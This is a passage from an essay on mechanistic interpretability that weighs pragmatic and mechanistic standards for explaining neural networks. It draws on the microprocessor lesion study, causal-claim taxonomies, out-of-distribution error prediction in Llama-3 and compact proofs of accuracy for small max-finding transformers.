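Anyone who has the six equations of the toy reverser can predict each of its outputs by calculation. Likewise, a trained network's weights determine its output for every input, and what the output would be if we changed one of its parts. So an account of why the arithmetic reverses a list can't improve the predictions of someone with all the weights and unlimited time. If it has practical value, it must save work or help people foresee failures they wouldn't have thought to test for.

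### Judging explanations by their use

Engineers may be content to know much less than all of a network's weights. If they know which components matter, they know which to watch and which to change, and they may not care why these components carry out the computation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports a great many conflicting explanations of one small network, then describes a pragmatic stance of this kind. If an explanation helps people predict and control a network, it may not matter that other explanations would do so equally well. Physicists already accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which assume different basic entities but yield the same predictions.

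Researchers have appealed to this stance in a dispute about interventions. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention may activate a dormant pathway in a network and so produce an explanation that misrepresents how the network works. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that people can still use explanations found by distributed alignment search to predict and manipulate the network. That answer is sufficient for a pragmatist, but less reassuring to someone who wants to know what the network does without intervention.

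AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that full accounts of large models are probably out of reach. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long. If such a short explanation were possible, according to the article, the model itself could probably be far smaller. Much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule covers, so a short explanation will leave out many of the cases where safety is most at stake. The article recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can strengthen or suppress without knowing the underlying mechanism. Its author, who works on this approach, reports using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge from them.

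The argument about size is strongest against explaining a whole model at once. Someone who wants to know how a model picks the right name in a sentence doesn't need a summary of all its weights. The point about unusual cases also counts against the recommended alternative, because a control method tested only on ordinary cases may fail on unusual ones.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a related objection to a proposal by Neel Nanda and colleagues that researchers should choose measurable tasks that stand in for their real goal, and judge their methods by success on those tasks. They argue that such success is informative only if it depends on something that also holds outside the chosen tasks. To know that it does, researchers have to rule out other internal explanations under which a method would succeed on the chosen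 tasks but fail on the real goal.

### Complete access to a chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip as it started three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they treated as its behaviours.

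They first disabled one transistor at a time, as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but none was a "Donkey Kong transistor" dedicated to that game. The transistors make up circuits for simple operations such as addition, and one game may need a circuit that another doesn't use.

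Jonas and Kording then recorded the chip's activity. They counted each switch from off to on as a spike, like the firing of a neuron, and found transistors whose firing varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. They knew that these transistors had no direct role in setting the brightness. They also tried to infer which regions of the chip influence each other by testing whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another. This method correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which collects results. For Pitfall, it did not detect the accumulator's effect on the registers. When they summarised the activity of all the transistors with six patterns, some patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but this revealed little about how the chip processes information.

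They had a clear idea of what was missing. The processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out on the numbers in its registers and stores the result. The circuit that does this includes an adder, which is made of smaller adders, which consist of logic gates made of transistors.

Knowing that a circuit is an adder, and why it adds, helps us predict what a fault will do. An eight-bit adder can add in base two the way we add on paper, one column at a time, carrying a 1 to the next column when necessary. Suppose a fault keeps the carry from the fourth column to the fifth at 0. That carry is worth 16, so we can predict that 9 + 9 will come out as 2, while 16 + 16 will still give 32. The record of disabled transistors would show only which of the three games no longer start, and Jonas and Kording say that such findings are unlikely to generalise to other games.

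A mechanist can correctly reply that single transistors were the wrong components, and that an account in terms of adders and gates is a mechanistic explanation. Jonas and Kording would probably agree. But the term "adder" already describes what the circuit computes, as "line detector" did in the explanation of how a network detects curves. The study shows that someone can know every causal fact about small parts and still lack this description, but not that an explanation in terms of adders would need anything more.

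Jonas told Science News (*What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*) that some people accused him of taking the comparison with brains too far and attacking a straw man, though the neuroscientist Anthony Zador praised the paper for saying what most thoughtful people already believed. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, and that evolution works very differently from a team of engineers. They also call their use of the methods naive. A whole game involves many operations at once, and they accept that damage would be easier to interpret if the chip repeated a single one. They think isolating one operation in a brain is extremely difficult. It is much easier in an artificial network because researchers can choose a narrow task, as Wang and colleagues did with sentences about Mary and John.

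### What an intervention licenses

Even in a narrow task, an intervention supports fewer conclusions than people often draw from it. Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates what goes together with what, what changes when we intervene, and what would have happened in a particular case. They illustrate it with a language model that refuses harmful requests:

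| Finding | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| The activations in a layer predict whether the model refuses | We can read refusal off this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Changing these activations changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism for refusal, or the effect extends to new kinds of attack |
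| On one prompt, a certain change would have made the model refuse | The change would have worked on that prompt | It would work on other prompts |

They also looked at 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and found that about half could be read as going beyond the evidence. This estimate is rough because it depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which researchers may use out of habit.

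Claims about a single case need the strongest evidence. We can rerun the same prompt on a network with a component switched off, but the result depends on what else we hold fixed. When Wang and colleagues removed the three attention heads that copy the right name, other heads took over and the model did almost as well. If they had kept those other heads as they were, the three would have looked far more important. Both results are correct, but for different questions about whether the model needs the three heads.

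A network may produce one behaviour by several internal routes. Joshi and colleagues point out that if changing one set of components changes the output, changing another set may do the same. A finding about particular components may therefore not hold for other prompts or other networks. Networks trained on modular addition, for example, can use either the clock or the pizza algorithm. AI Frontiers gives two cases from language models. A neuron in BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but in another dataset it responded most to quite different ones. DeepMind researchers spent months finding components involved in a task in the much larger model Chinchilla, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

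These cases are a problem for anyone who stops at a list of components that mattered in one set of tests, but explaining the realisation doesn't automatically avoid the problem. If a network uses the clock algorithm, an explanation of why that algorithm adds numbers lets us work out on which inputs it should work. The same explanation doesn't help with a network that uses the pizza algorithm. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the assumptions under which their evidence singles out one explanation, or one group of explanations that can't be distinguished on that evidence. They don't ask for an account of the realisation either.

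### Predicting when a model will be wrong

Geiger and colleagues connect realisation with prediction more directly. As in their example of the child and the arrows, knowing the algorithm helps us predict what a system will do with new inputs only if the system feeds them into the same process. They think we can expect this when the states we have matched to the algorithm are ones the system itself uses. They think we also need to know how a system learns to predict what it will do after further training.

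As evidence, they cite an experiment in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025). Huang and colleagues tried to predict whether a language model would answer correctly when prompts differed from those they had studied. In one task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to say whether a price lay between two others. It was right 96% of the time with ordinary prices, and 91% of the time after changes such as replacing the dollar sign with the lira sign.

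Their most successful method starts with a variable that earlier interventions have located in the model. For each new prompt, it copies the activations that carry this variable into several runs that the model is known to get right. If the outputs change as the algorithm predicts, the method counts this as a sign that the model's answer to the new prompt is right. Huang and colleagues scored each method by how often it would rank a right answer above a wrong one, where guessing scores 0.5:

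| Method | Ordinary prices | Changed currency |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| A classifier trained on activations at the last word or symbol | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| A classifier trained on the variable's activations | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Copying the variable into other runs | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The classifiers did best on ordinary prices but much worse once the currency changed. Even the classifier applied to the right location lost most of its advantage over guessing. The copying method held up better, apparently because it tests whether the variable still performs its function. It was the best method in eight of ten such comparisons across five tasks.

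Huang and colleagues found variables in the model with distributed alignment search and used them to predict its mistakes, without explaining how its weights compare two prices. This is good evidence that knowledge of causal roles helps with prediction, but it doesn't show that people also need to know why the network realises the algorithm. The results therefore favour the view that a causally faithful mapping is enough, at least for predicting mistakes. Some variables in early layers passed the intervention tests but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

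### How much work understanding saves

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues measured the value of understanding a network by how much calculation it takes to prove that the network is accurate. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were correct 99.92% of the time.

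Each network has one attention head, which divides its attention among the four numbers and copies them to the output in proportion. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. For the list 10, 12, 9, 11, the number 12 gets about 71% of the attention, 11 gets 21%, 10 gets 6% and 9 gets 2%. Even if the other three numbers are all 11, the 12 gets more attention than the three of them together, because three is less than 3.4. This mostly explains why the network finds the largest number. It also suggests that a network for lists of five would need a larger multiplier, since four 11s would otherwise get more attention than a single 12.

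One can prove how accurate such a network is by running it on all 16.8 million lists, which takes no understanding at all. Gross and colleagues wrote 101 other proof strategies that use facts about the mechanism to avoid checking every list. Each strategy guarantees that the accuracy is at least a certain figure:

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Average guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking every list | Nothing about the inside of the network | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
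| Cubic | The network's separate paths, and the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best sub-cubic | Also that attention depends on the size of a number, almost regardless of which number comes last | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof saves so much work because it considers only lists with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues show that if the network is right on the relevant lists of this kind, it must also be right on the more varied ones. The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because their simplifications aren't quite true of the network. But understanding the network also improves the guarantee when the proof's length stays about the same. Some quantities vary a great deal with one number and hardly at all with another. A proof that ignores this guarantees only 35%, while the best sub-cubic proof guarantees 70%.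 The guarantees were also better for networks whose attention followed the simple rule more closely.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to grade explanations, since a good explanation should make the proof short and the guarantee tight. The discussion of spurious mappings lacked a measure of how far an account of the realisation improves on a long table of cases, and the length of the proof would supply one.

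A pragmatist will answer that nobody needs a proof to estimate accuracy. Running the network on 10,000 random lists would give its accuracy to within about a tenth of a percentage point, with far less work than checking every possible list. For lists drawn in the same way, that is a better estimate than any of the short proofs provides. But it is little help in predicting accuracy on an unusual selection of lists, such as lists of nearly equal numbers. Gross and colleagues say that their method extends easily to other selections. They also worked out the mechanism in one network and then confirmed it in the others, although each had its own weights.

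The main obstacle was error with no structure that anyone could describe. To simplify the attention rule, Gross and colleagues tried replacing each of several arrays of weights with a simpler one. Each replacement was nearly right, but a proof has to allow for the worst way the small errors could combine. That worst case was orders of magnitude worse than what happened in the network, so the guarantee was useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. Yip and colleagues had a similar problem, because the error bound they could prove for their integral was many times larger than the error they measured. If this is common in large networks, there may be no short and complete account of the realisation, even if people understand the main idea of the algorithm.

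### A test that could decide the matter

None of these studies compares two explanations of one network that differ only in whether they account for how it realises the computation. A fair comparison would give two groups of people the same description of the components, the same mapping to an algorithm and the same intervention results. One group would also get an argument that derives the algorithm from the weights. The other would get something of equal length, such as further intervention results, so that both had the same amount to read. Both groups would then predict the network's behaviour on inputs not used to develop either explanation, with equal time and without running the network.

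The hand-written network for the same-or-different task shows what the argument could contribute. Suppose the mapping and its 256 matching runs are all we have, and someone asks about the pairs (0, 200) and (3, 4). Both pairs differ, so we would predict the answer yes. The formula from the weights gives

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|200-1|-0.99\,(200+1)\big)=0.01$$

so the network will wrongly answer no. The formula also tells us how to correct the mistake. If we change the two weights of −0.99 to −0.999, the network will answer correctly until one distance is 1,999 times the other, instead of 199.

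Someone wrote that network by hand, so a trained one would make a better test. The networks of Gross and colleagues would be suitable because they get some lists wrong, about 13,000 of the 16.8 million on average. The groups could predict which ones. Based on the account of how attention works, they could look at lists in which the largest number occurs once, alongside three copies of the number just below it, since the margin is narrow there. They could also look at lists of only very small numbers, because on that account the head copies numbers below about seven less reliably. The groups could also predict the effect of disabling a component, or suggest a change to the weights that would remove a mistake.

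A mechanist might object that the factor of 3.4 is simply a fact about the mechanism. In that case, both groups should have it, and only one should get the argument that three copies of the next number can't outweigh the largest. If the two groups then did equally well, leaving out the argument would not have hurt prediction or control for this network. If the group with the argument did better, leaving it out would have hurt, even though both groups had the same facts about the components. The result might also depend on the size of the network. People may work out the argument for themselves when the network is this small, and there may not yet be an argument to give them for a large language model.
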